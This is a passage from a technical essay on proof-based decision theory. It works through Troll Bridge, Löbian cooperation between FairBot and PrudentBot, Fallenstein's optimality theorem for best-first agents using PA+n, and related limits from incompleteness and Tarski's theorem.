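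For this agent, the first reply is too large a concession and the second is unnecessary. PA proves from the universe's code that staying off the bridge yields 0, so the agent gets a yes by its fourth question. It never reaches its default or any question about −10, so changing them has no effect. Armstrong later proposed a more general agent that searches through all utilities, and accepted Demski's answer that the proof still works because of this guaranteed 0. The default does matter for an agent with fewer questions. If Eisenstat's agent took action 1 by default, it would take action 1 in every model and receive 10.

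The order of the questions matters too, although Demski's sketch for the general agent suggests that the proof would survive any order. Line 7 of the table relies on crossing being the first action that the agent asks about. Without that, the argument fails, as the ranks show:

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about crossing first | crosses, −10 | stays off, 0 | stays off, 0 |
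| Asks about staying off first | stays off, 0 | crosses, 10 | crosses, 10 |

The second agent crosses safely in the standard model. At rank 1 it crosses for what looks like a bad reason, that PA supposedly proves it won't, but PA is consistent there, so the troll does nothing. A troll that blew up the bridge whenever PA refuted crossing would defeat this agent too. With that troll, the story becomes Fallenstein's problem with different payoffs, and neither order of questions gets the agent across. So although Troll Bridge is the better story, Fallenstein's condition is a more robust way to state the puzzle.

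### Would crossing really show that something is wrong?

Demski objects to the agent's reason for avoiding the bridge, not to its decision. The decision makes sense because the bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, and a proof-based agent cannot prove its own logic consistent. But the agent ought to be uncertain about what would happen on the bridge, and instead it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as though it could make PA inconsistent by walking across.

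Several readers thought the reasoning was fine. One argued roughly as follows. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. But only an inconsistent logic proves its own consistency, so the bridge blows up.

The complete version of this proof has two cases, because the agent can cross for only two reasons. In the first case, the agent crosses because PA proves A=cross → U=10. PA can verify that the answer to the agent's first question is yes, so it also proves that the agent crosses, and therefore that U=10. Crossing gives U=10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. PA also proves the second incompleteness theorem for itself, so it proves that it is inconsistent. In the second case, the agent crosses because PA proves A=cross → U=0. Crossing never gives U=0, so PA also proves that the agent doesn't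 cross. It therefore proves A=cross → U=10, and the same argument applies.

This version of the argument does not assume that PA can prove that crossing is bad. *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022), a popular retelling, calls the agent's argument circular because it requires the agent to accept that same argument as valid. The proof does not assume its conclusion, although Löb's theorem does look circular at first. The only self-reference is in the theorems of Löb and Gödel, which are sound.

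The proof in the table does not assume that the agent's logic is consistent or sound. An early draft of *Pitfalls with Proofs* assumed consistency, which the agent cannot prove, and a reader thought that the revised version assumed soundness instead. Another reader objected that any theory that proves "if P is provable, then P" must be inconsistent. That would follow if the theory proved this for every sentence P, but here PA proves it only for one sentence, which it also proves outright.

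So the implication is a theorem of PA, and because PA is sound, it is true in the standard model. But it is true there only because the agent does not cross. Whether the agent should use it to decide is still disputed.

Demski argues that the agent should work out an action's consequences without assuming that whoever takes it is a fool, and compares the agent to a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, and so rejects a winning move. Whether a move is foolish depends on its consequences, so the player has to work those out first.

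The reader who had defended the agent replied that such inferences can be sensible. People whose skill varies from day to day may learn from making a strange move that today is a bad day, and should be careful about moves that look especially good to bad players. Demski agreed, but said the inference goes wrong when the move looks foolish only because of the mistakes assumed to follow it. Demski also allowed that the proof-based agent might be more like the sensible player than the foolish one, because it never takes risks and so would cross only if something had gone wrong. The case against an agent that can weigh risks with probabilities seemed much clearer.

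Readers also argued about what it means to control a fact. One imagined a person who would jump off a roof only after falsely proving that jumping was wise, and asked whether that person could choose to be insane by choosing to jump. Another pointed out that the consistency of the logic determines what the agent does, not the other way around. Demski agreed, and explained that the agent only behaves *as if* it controlled the logic's consistency, in that it uses the implication to pick its action.

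A third reader was willing to grant that the agent has real control over PA. The reader argued that if a ball both stopped rolling and kept rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so an agent that uses PA and cannot rule out PA's inconsistency cannot rule out such a ball either. This argument confuses a contradiction with a proof of one. Even in a model of PA where the statement "PA is inconsistent" is true, no statement is both true and false. As Demski replied, an agent that uses PA can be sure that the world is consistent without being sure that PA is.

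The most useful suggestion in the discussion is to separate an observer's point of view from the agent's. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. In practice, a hardware fault would be a likelier explanation, but the code describes a machine that has no faults. The agent is in a different position because it uses the implication to decide whether to cross at all, which Demski said was exactly the problem.

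### A bad sign or a bad effect?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about ordinary choices. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn about. Smokers are more likely to have the lesion, so the theory appears to advise against smoking. Causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects, so it permits smoking.

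In Demski's parallel, inconsistency plays the role of the lesion. It would make the agent cross, just as the lesion makes people smoke, and it would separately cause the harm, through the troll. In both cases the agent avoids an action because the action is a sign of trouble. Demski's explanation is that both kinds of agent add the action to what they already know and see what follows. For the proof-based agent, the deduction theorem makes this description exact.

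The parallel is imperfect in a way that makes the proof-based agent look worse. Some smokers in the story do have the lesion, so a person who avoids smoking is responding to a real correlation. PA is consistent, so the inconsistency that the agent guards against does not exist. Crossing correlates with inconsistency only across models of PA, and the agent's own code produces that correlation.

### Reasoning from an action back to its cause

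Eisenstat locates the mistake in a single step. The proof about the consistency bet assumes that the agent takes action 1, and concludes in line 2 that its proof search must have succeeded. The search causes the action, so this step, though logically valid, reasons backwards from an effect to its cause, which we don't normally do when we ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Line 3 in each of the other two proofs is the same kind of step.

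Causal reasoning has a standard way to prevent this. A Bayesian network represents causes and effects as points joined by arrows. To find out what would happen if we forced a variable to take a certain value, we first delete the arrows that lead into it. The change then affects only what comes after that variable, not its causes. If we could do this to the agent's action, assuming A=1 would not affect the result of the search or the consistency of PA. Eisenstat concludes that logic has no good equivalent of this operation yet.

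The difficulty is that a formal theory contains implications but does not represent the direction of causation. A reader of *Troll Bridge* suggested adding a causal order to the logic, so that the agent would reject any proof that reasons from effect to cause. This rule would need care, because some of those inferences are useful. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs its own search for the proof on which the agent acts. The agent may have to reason from its action to the result of that search, and then to the prediction, to see that the predictor will foresee its choice. The inference from the action to the search result is the same kind of step that goes wrong on the bridge.

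Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) reports that Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory in a very broad sense that covers any agent whose counterfactuals are not inferences from its action. An agent that does rely on such inferences can hardly avoid concluding that crossing would be bad. If it accepts that crossing implies disaster and supposes that it crosses, disaster follows by elementary logic.

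If the agent's counterfactuals are separate from its proofs, the Löbian argument fails at another point. Suppose the agent expects 10 from crossing and 0 from staying off, and acts on those expectations whatever PA proves. Even if PA proves that crossing leads to disaster, as line 1 assumes, this agent crosses. Its crossing therefore no longer shows that PA has proved anything good about the bridge, and line 3 fails. In terms of ranks, the agent crosses in every model and receives −10 at rank 0 and 10 at every other rank, so PA proves neither utility for crossing. This is the uncertainty that Demski originally thought appropriate, and in the standard model the agent gets across.

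Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations about an action differ from what it would expect on learning that it had taken the action, someone can sell it a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Demski proposes that the two expectations agree in every situation that actually arises, but be allowed to differ inside a hypothetical argument such as the Löbian proof. The agent above meets this condition on the bridge, but only because its expectations were chosen to meet it. Demski had not yet found a general method for producing such expectations.

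## What happens when other agents or predictors are involved?

A universe that never consults the oracle can cause the same trouble as the consistency bet if it contains a second agent that searches for proofs. The second agent also behaves oddly at low ranks, and its behaviour helps determine the outcomes of the first agent's actions.

### Two agents that differ in one detail

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, yet both get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

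Two players in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma can both use Slepnev's 2011 algorithm, which gives up if some action has no provable utility. According to *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the proof for Newcomb's problem transfers easily to this game. If both agents test cooperation first, the chicken rule makes them both cooperate at rank 0 and both defect at rank 1. From rank 2 on, each finds that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so both cooperate.

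Now change one detail, so that agent A still tests C first but agent B tests D first:

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order: moves | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| Same order: payoffs | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Opposite orders: moves of A, B | C, D | D, C | D, D | both give up |
| Opposite orders: payoffs of A, B | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | – |

If the agents use opposite orders, the chicken rule makes them choose different actions at ranks 0 and 1. At rank 2, each agent finds that defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 0, so both defect and get 1. Defecting has then given each agent 3 at one rank and 1 at another, so from rank 3 on PA proves no single utility for it, and both agents give up. The payoff for giving up doesn't affect this calculation, because neither agent takes an action at those ranks.

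This game is Karl's 2013 example, which used only the inconsistent world to show that agent B gives up. B defects there and gets 3, so PA cannot prove that defecting gives B any other utility. If B defected in the standard model, it would therefore get 3, which requires A to cooperate. But A gets 0 for cooperating in the inconsistent world, so PA cannot prove that cooperating gives A anything better, and A has no reason to do it. B therefore does not defect. It does not cooperate either, since it would need a proof that cooperating gives it more than 3. The table also shows that A gives up, because of what happens at ranks 1 and 2, where PA is consistent.

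PA does prove that an agent that defects gets at least 1. If the agents compared provable lower bounds instead of exact utilities, they would both defect from rank 2 on and get 1 each. That is better than giving up without making a move, but mutual defection is the outcome that cooperation was supposed to avoid.

Best-first agents that try actions in opposite orders have a similar problem. If A tries C first and B tries D first at each utility, their moves at ranks 0 to 3 are CD, DD, DC and CC. By then each action has had two different payoffs for each agent, so from rank 4 on every answer is no and both agents take their defaults. If both agents use the same order, they cooperate from rank 2 on, whichever action they try first.

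In the discussion of Karl's example, a reader suggested that each agent go through all theorems of PA and act on the first one that rules out an action. Karl replied that two such agents could safely use different orders if PA proved that, whenever both find such a theorem, the first ones they find rule out the same action. Otherwise, the agents act differently in some model, and the problem returns. With two actions and a fixed list for each agent, Karl's condition holds only if the lists match.

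In Nisan's proof of cooperation, both agents test D first. Nisan wrote a separate proof for the game with the labels C and D exchanged, because Nisan's agent defects when it finds no proof that cooperating is better. Both proofs rely on the two agents acting alike at ranks 0 and 1. A comment under Slepnev's post calls the case of identical programs and payoffs trivial, and says that for players with different payoffs "we have no foothold at all."

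### Running an agent and predicting it by proof

A predictor can cause similar trouble without having any goals of its own. In the earlier version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent's program, so the prediction matches the action at every rank. Suppose the predictor instead asks whether PA proves that the agent will take only the second box:

```
def U():
    if Provable("A=1"):
        second_box = 1000000
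    else:
        second_box = 0
    if A() == 1:
        return second_box
    return second_box + 1000
```

A program that always takes only the second box still gets 1,000,000, because PA can prove what it does. The best-first agent gets nothing:

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A=1 provable? | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Action | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
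| Utility | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

At rank 1 the agent takes both boxes, as it did when the predictor ran the agent's program. This time it gets 1,001,000, because the predictor filled the second box based on the agent's action at rank 0. At rank 2 it is still provable that taking both yields 1,001,000, so the agent takes both again, but now the second box is empty. At rank 3 the agent acts on a proof that taking only the second box yields 1,000,000, and gets 0. By rank 4 each action has had two different payoffs, so it is no longer provable that either action yields a particular payoff, and the agent takes only the second box by default. It does the same in the standard model, which is the choice the predictor is meant to reward, but the box is empty because PA cannot prove that the agent makes this choice.

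If the agent tries action 2 first, it also takes only the second box and gets 0. A program that always takes both boxes would get 1,000.

When a universe runs the agent, the payoff at each rank depends on the agent's action at that rank. If the universe instead predicts the agent by proof, the payoff depends on the agent's actions at all lower ranks, including its actions in the inconsistent world. Even if the agent's real action matches the desired one, that action cannot change what the agent does at those lower ranks.

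### Two universes that no such agent can win

Patrick LaVictoire proved in 2015 that this weakness affects every agent whose action depends only on the answers of a provability oracle. The proof, which LaVictoire worked out with Marcello Herreshoff, uses two universes that reward predictability. They ignore what the agent does, except through what PA proves about it:

```
def U1():
    return 10 if Provable("A=1") else 0

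def U2():
    return 10 if Provable("A=2") else 0
```

No single proof-based design gets 10 in both U1 and U2, although a program that always returns 1 gets 10 in U1 and one that always returns 2 gets 10 in U2. Suppose a design did get 10 in both. PA would then prove that it takes action 1 in U1 and action 2 in U2, so it would take those actions in every model of PA, including an inconsistent world. But in an inconsistent world the oracle answers yes to every question, so the design gets the same answers in both universes and takes the same action, which is a contradiction.

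LaVictoire's version of the argument works within PA. PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, the design acts the same way in both universes. If PA also proved that the design acts differently in the two universes, PA would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

The best-first agent wins U1 and loses U2, if it tries action 1 first:

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and above |
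|---|---|---|---|---|
| In U1: action, utility | 1, 10 | 1, 10 | 1, 10 | 1, 10 |
| In U2: action, utility | 1, 10 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

In U2 the agent actually takes action 2, but it gets no reward because it takes action 1 at ranks 0 and 1. PA+2 proves that the agent takes action 2, but the universe checks only for a proof in PA.

The theorem does not cover programs that read the universe's code directly. A program could compare that code with the text of U1, returning 1 if they match and 2 otherwise. This comparison gives the same result at every rank, so PA can prove which action the program takes in each universe, and the program wins in both. But the program would fail if someone rewrote U1 in an equivalent form, whereas an agent that reasons by proof is supposed to recognise such equivalences.

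LaVictoire presented the example as a limit on Fallenstein's theorem that the best-first agent performs optimally with suitable extra axioms. The theorem covers universes that run the agent, but U1 and U2 only predict it.

### Would a stronger predictor help?

PA+2 can prove what the agent does in U2, so one might give the predictor stronger axioms. A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that a single agent could win in both universes if those universes checked provability in PA+100 instead of PA. The agent would do one thing if its proof search succeeded and another if it failed.

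Whether this works depends on what the agent may ask. Suppose it asks whether PA proves that the universe's code is the text of U2, and takes action 2 if the answer is yes and action 1 otherwise. In U2 it always takes action 2. In U1 it takes action 2 at rank 0 and action 1 at every higher rank, so even PA+1 proves that it takes action 1. The agent therefore wins in both universes.

LaVictoire's definition, however, lets the agent ask only about its own action and the outcome. At every rank up to and including 100, PA+100 counts as inconsistent, so the outcome is 10 in both universes whatever the agent does. The agent therefore gets the same answers in both universes at those ranks and takes the same action. PA+100 proves only what is true at every rank from 100 up, so it cannot prove that the agent acts differently in the two universes. The theorem still holds for these agents, with rank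 100 in place of rank 0.

The post itself refutes a conjecture of LaVictoire's. The conjecture was that a predictor using PA+n would always foresee the agent's action, and the agent would do well, if n was larger than the number of questions the agent asks. We can see how the first part fails with a universe where action 2 pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise. The best-first agent asks at most six questions here:

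| | Ranks 0 to 100 | Rank 101 | Rank 102 | Rank 103 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does PA+100 prove A=2? | yes | no | no | no |
| Action | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Utility | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the standard model, the agent takes action 2, but PA+100 cannot prove this because the agent takes action 1 at ranks 100 and 101. PA+102 can prove it, but if the universe used PA+102, the same pattern would appear two ranks higher. The post's agent uses a stronger theory for each successive question, but this makes no difference in this universe.

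Swapping the payoffs of 10 and 0 gives a counterexample to the second part of the conjecture. The universe becomes Fallenstein's penalty problem with a stronger predictor. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, while a program that always takes action 1 gets 10.

### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

Predicting by proof can also work very well. Barasz and colleagues study programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. An older solution, which they call CliqueBot, cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that two economists independently proposed this idea, one as a BASIC program and the other as a formula of recursion theory. These two versions would defect against each other because their texts differ.

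FairBot avoids this by cooperating exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Because PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, each waits for a proof about the other, and mutual defection seems just as possible as mutual cooperation. Slepnev first showed that they cooperate. Let X mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and Y mean "the second FairBot cooperates":

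| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □X → Y and □Y → X | The code of the two programs |
| 2 | □(X and Y) → (□X and □Y) | A proof of both gives a proof of each |
| 3 | □(X and Y) → (X and Y) | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | X and Y | Line 3 and Löb's theorem |

The proof works even if the two programs have different source code. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even search for proofs in incompatible theories, such as PA+1 and PA + ¬Con(PA).

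Both FairBots cooperate at rank 0 because everything counts as provable there. This makes cooperation provable at rank 1, so they cooperate there too, and so on at every rank. Rank 0, the inconsistent world, helps FairBot because its action there is the one that the other player needs to prove. Slepnev's agents with opposite orders don't get this help, because at rank 0 one plays C and the other plays D.

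FairBot's rule is therefore less neutral than it looks. A program that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects seems more generous. But two copies of this program defect at rank 0, where their defection counts as provable, and so they defect at every rank. Against FairBot, the generous program defects at rank 0 but cooperates from rank 1 on, while FairBot does the reverse and exploits it. A related criticism, made in the comment about players with different payoffs, is that Löbian cooperation works only by favouring one outcome in advance.

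### Telling a partner from a pushover

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect and get 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues improve on FairBot with PrudentBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

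| Moves of | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |

The first two rows show why the second test needs PA+1. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with DefectBot in the inconsistent world, so PA cannot prove that they defect against it. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would fail its own second test from rank 1 on and defect against itself. PA+1 has no models of rank 0, so it can prove that both bots defect against DefectBot.

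PrudentBot also needs to check how its opponent acts toward a third program. Once FairBot provably cooperates with PrudentBot, a test based only on the opponent's move against PrudentBot cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that any agent limited to such tests will cooperate with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot.

Even PrudentBot is not best against every opponent. The paper's TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with players that provably cooperate with DefectBot. The WaitFairBot programs use the ranks directly. WaitFairBot number K defects at every rank up to K, and at each higher rank it cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with it at every lower rank from K upwards.

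Barasz and colleagues state that any agent of their kind that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They omit the proof because of its length, but it is short when written in terms of ranks. Below rank K, WaitFairBot acts exactly like DefectBot against everyone. The agent's move at rank K depends only on those lower ranks, so it matches the agent's move against DefectBot at rank K. If K is large enough for that move to have settled, the agent defects. WaitFairBot therefore defects at every rank above K, even if the agent would have cooperated with it later.

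## Do stronger axioms solve the problem?

PrudentBot can pass its second test because PA+1 has no models of rank 0. A proof-based agent might use the same remedy. Con(PA) is true, so the agent can add it to its axioms. It then no longer has to allow for worlds where PA is inconsistent.

### The consistency bet with PA+1

Suppose the best-first agent asks whether PA+1 proves each action-utility implication, while the universe still checks whether PA proves 0=1. At rank k, a sentence counts as provable in PA+1 if it is true at every rank from 1 to k−1. At ranks 0 and 1 that range is empty, so the oracle answers yes to every question.

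The agent then behaves as it did with PA+1 in Fallenstein's penalty problem when it tried action 1 first. It takes action 1 at every rank. It receives 0 at rank 0 and 10 at every higher rank, so it receives 10 in the standard model.

The order of the questions doesn't matter here, unlike in the penalty problem. PA+1 proves A=1 → U=10 from the universe's code alone, so an agent that asks about action 2 first also gets 10. An agent using PA+1 also crosses Troll Bridge safely, as long as the troll checks only PA.

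A troll who cares about the agent's own logic would check PA+1 instead. In the consistency bet, the same change makes action 1 pay 10 if PA+1 is consistent and 0 if it is not. PA+1 counts as inconsistent at ranks 0 and 1. The table shows the results for agents that try action 1 first:

| Bet on | Agent's theory | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con(PA) | PA | 1, 0 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
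| Con(PA) | PA+1 | 1, 0 | 1, 10 | 1, 10 | 1, 10 |
| Con(PA+1) | PA+1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Con(PA+1) | PA+2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 10 | 1, 10 |

In the third row, the original failure recurs one rank higher. Models of rank 1 satisfy PA+1, and in them the agent takes action 1 and loses, so PA+1 does not prove that action 1 pays 10. Trying action 2 first would prevent this failure, as it did for the PA agent in the original bet. Using PA+2 prevents it whichever action the agent tries first, but the failure recurs when the bet is on Con(PA+2).

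### An axiom for every fair problem

For any one bet, then, some theory in the sequence is strong enough. Benja Fallenstein proved a general result of this kind in 2015, for problems that meet a precise definition of fairness.

A problem is *extensional* if any two programs that take the same action receive the same utility. It is *provably extensional* if PA proves this for every pair of programs. This is easy to check when the universe uses the agent only by running it, as in the consistency bet and the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem.

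Stronger axioms can fail to solve the problem when the agent's payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent. For example, one program always returns 1, and another returns 1 if PA is consistent and 2 otherwise. Both return 1, but PA proves this only of the first. If the universe gives an agent 10 when PA proves A=1 and nothing otherwise, the first program gets 10 and the second gets nothing.

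Fallenstein's theorem covers decision problems whose payoffs depend on the agent's action and on what is provable. If such a problem is provably extensional, there is a true sentence φ such that the best-first agent gets the best available payoff when it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom.

The proof constructs a sentence φ that states, for each action, what the program that always takes that action receives. In the consistency bet, φ states that "always 1" receives 10 and "always 2" receives 5. PA proves that this is equivalent to Con(PA), so adding φ to PA gives PA+1. Let u be the best payoff that φ lists, and let a be the first action that yields it.

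1. PA with φ proves A=a → U=u. If the agent takes action a, it does the same as the program that always takes a. By provable extensionality it receives the same utility, and φ states that this is u.
2. The search therefore stops at that question or earlier. Suppose it stops earlier, at a proof that some action b yields v. The agent takes b, and because the axioms are true, it receives v.
3. A question that comes earlier has either a higher utility or the same utility with an earlier action. No action yields more than u, and no action before a yields u, so the search cannot have stopped earlier.
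4. The agent takes action a and receives u. No other program can do better, because every program takes some action and receives the payoff that φ lists for it.

The result also holds for agents that use the chicken rule, according to a note under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*.

φ tells the agent the payoff of every action, which looks like cheating. Paul Christiano suggested a version that needs weaker assumptions, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives the proof. The best-first agent does at least as well as any rival whose choices depend on a provability oracle, provided that the best-first agent's axioms are true and prove which action the rival takes and what it receives. Suppose the rival takes b and receives v. By provable extensionality, the axioms also prove A=b → U=v, so the search finds a yes at that question or an earlier one, and every earlier question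 concerns a payoff at least as good as v.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then removed the need for a special axiom. The payoff of a program that always takes the same action is a sentence built from boxes and connectives. A sentence with n boxes settles by rank n, so PA+n proves every fact listed in φ if n is large enough. A designer can find a sufficient n by counting the boxes in these payoffs. The original bet needs n = 1, for □⊥, and the bet on Con(PA+1) needs n = 2, for □□⊥.

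### Where the word "provably" matters

The theorem does not extend to universes that use proofs to predict the agent, as LaVictoire's pair of universes showed. Those universes are obviously unfair, since they can give two programs different payoffs for the same action. Fallenstein's penalty problem is less clear-cut. In it, action 1 yields 0 if PA proves that the agent does not take it. The problem is extensional, because no program that takes action 1 receives the penalty, but PA cannot prove this.

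No amount of climbing helps an agent that tries action 2 first in this universe. PA+1 did not help it, and PA+n fails in the same way:

| | Ranks 0 to n | Rank n+1 | Rank n+2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, utility | 2, 5 | 1, 0 | 2, 5 |

The one loss at rank n+1 is enough to rule out a proof that action 1 pays 10.

Oddly, a weaker axiom works. Suppose the same agent uses PA with the extra axiom □□⊥ → □⊥, which is false only at rank 1. The agent takes action 2 at rank 0, and at rank 1 it takes action 1 and incurs the penalty. Because the axiom is false at rank 1, the loss there is not a counterexample to anything the agent's theory proves. At rank 2 the agent takes action 1 again. The penalty does not apply this time, because the agent took action 1 at rank 1, so it receives 10 at rank 2 and at every higher rank. PA+2 is stronger, since it proves this axiom, yet an agent that uses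 PA+2 still gets 5. Outside the provably extensional problems, a theory helps if it leaves out the right worlds, and a stronger theory may not do that.

### Evil problems

The theorem supplies a suitable n for each problem. It would be better to have one n for all of them, but universes that reward players for acting differently from one particular agent rule this out. A LessWrong user called drnickbone devised these "evil" problems, and Fallenstein translated them into provability logic:

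```
def U():
    if A() == victim():
        return 5
    return 10
```

Here victim() returns the action that the chosen agent would take if it were the player. The problem is provably extensional, because the victim's action is fixed and the universe uses A() only by running it. When the victim is the player, A() and victim() always return the same action, and the victim receives 5.

Suppose the victim is the best-first agent with PA:

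| Player | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim, using PA | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| The same agent with PA+2 | 1, 5 | 1, 10 | 1, 5 | 2, 10 |

PA+2 proves that the victim takes action 1, so an agent with PA+2 can prove that action 2 yields 10. If the victim uses PA+n instead, it takes action 1 at every rank except n+1, and a player needs PA+(n+2) to prove what it does. So for every n there is a fair problem in which the agent gets 5 with PA+n and 10 with PA+(n+2). Letting the agent read the universe's code and choose its own n would not help, because that agent is also a fixed program and could be the victim in another such problem.

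It is debatable whether this is a defect in the agent. One reader of Fallenstein's work called the setup a computational trick because it includes a question chosen to be slightly too hard for the victim. On this view, the winner knows more than the victim but isn't wiser, and the victim would do equally well with the same information. This fits Christiano's version of the theorem, whose guarantee that the agent will match a competitor applies only if the agent's axioms prove what the competitor does.

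Choosing at random does not let a victim escape a version of the problem that drnickbone had already proposed, even if the universe cannot observe the random numbers. The same reader had thought this would work. In this version, the universe offers at least three actions and rewards whichever one the victim is least likely to take. With ten actions, the victim takes the rewarded action at most a tenth of the time, while a program that always takes that action wins every time.

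### Why not assume "I am consistent"?

Each new theory in the sequence asserts the consistency of the previous one, so none of them asserts the consistency of the latest. One attempted fix is a single axiom that asserts the consistency of the theory containing it. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, credits Stephen Kleene with noticing how to write such an axiom. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C that PA proves equivalent to "PA with C as an extra axiom is consistent".

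C is false. PA with C proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The ranks give the same result. PA with C is consistent exactly when PA does not refute C, so C is equivalent to ¬□¬C. Then ¬C is equivalent to □¬C, which makes ¬C a Henkin sentence, one equivalent to its own provability. PA proves every such sentence, so PA refutes C.

An agent that adopts C as an axiom is worse off than one that does not. Its theory proves everything, so the oracle answers yes to the agent's first question in every universe. In the standard model, the agent therefore behaves as the original agent does at rank 0.

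A reader in a LessWrong discussion of self-modifying agents proposed a gentler rule, under which an agent acts if it can prove that the action is good *assuming* that the agent is consistent. If the assumption is that PA is consistent, the deduction theorem shows that the agent is using PA+1 and has the same weaknesses. If the assumption is that the agent's whole system, including this assumption, is consistent, the agent is using C.

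PA comes close to proving its own consistency. Willard describes work by Sergei Artemov, who observed that PA can be split into a growing series of parts, each of which PA proves consistent. If a universe's bet concerned one of these parts, the ordinary PA agent would win it. But PA does not prove the single sentence that all the parts are consistent, and the agent would need to prove that sentence to win a bet on the whole of PA.

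### Past the finite rungs

The sequence of theories PA+n can be extended beyond finite n. Let PA+ω be the theory that contains the axioms of every PA+n. An agent that uses PA+ω gets the best payoff in every problem that Fallenstein's theorem covers, including all the evil problems aimed at a PA+n agent, because its axioms are true and include whichever PA+n the problem requires. This doesn't contradict the previous result. The theorem doesn't cover universes that involve questions about PA+ω, because those questions cannot be written with a fixed number of boxes. Such a universe can offer a bet on Con(PA+ω), and the payoff is then 5 again for the agent that tries action 1 first.

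We could next add Con(PA+ω) to get PA+(ω+1), and so on through the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. Alan Turing studied sequences of this kind in 1939. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) explains a difficulty that first appears at ω+1. To express "PA+ω is consistent" as a sentence of arithmetic, we have to choose a description of PA+ω's infinitely many axioms, and different descriptions of the same axioms can give consistency statements of different strength.

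Turing showed that for any true sentence stating that every number passes some mechanical test, such as Fermat's last theorem, there is some choice of description of the sequence for which the theory at ω+1 proves the sentence. A simple version of the trick describes a theory whose axioms are those of PA+ω, plus 0=1 if some number fails the test. No number fails, so these are exactly the axioms of PA+ω. But the statement that the theory described in this way is consistent implies that no number fails.

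The proof is useless for learning whether the sentence is true, because a reader must already know that it is true to recognise the description as a description of PA+ω. Turing wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value". Walsh reports that nobody has a precise definition of a "natural" description, which is an obstacle to using only natural ones.

In 1962, Solomon Feferman replaced the consistency statement added at each step with the stronger assumption that whatever the previous theory proves about any number is true of that number. Every true sentence of arithmetic then has a proof somewhere along a suitably described sequence of theories, as Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) recount in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. They also work out how long the sequences must be. A sequence of length ω+1 is enough for a true sentence with three alternating blocks of quantifiers ("for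 every x there is a y such that for every z ..."), while some true sentences with only two blocks need more than ω steps.

Pakhomov and colleagues point out that no single sequence can do this for every true sentence, even among those that say every number passes a test. If one did, a program could list the axioms of a consistent theory that proved every true sentence of that kind, contradicting the first incompleteness theorem. So the agent's designer is in much the same position as with Fallenstein's φ. Some true addition always settles the problem, but the designer may need to know the answer to choose a description that works.

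### An oracle for truth

An oracle for arithmetical truth would make this sequence unnecessary, because it could directly confirm Con(PA), Con(PA+ω) and every later consistency statement. But an agent that questions such an oracle about itself can produce a contradiction, as in the example of the universe that always pays 5. Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth explains the problem. It implies that "the oracle answers yes" has no translation into arithmetic, unlike "PA proves this sentence". If an agent uses a truth oracle, "the agent takes action 1" may therefore not be a sentence of arithmetic, in which case the oracle cannot be right or wrong about it.

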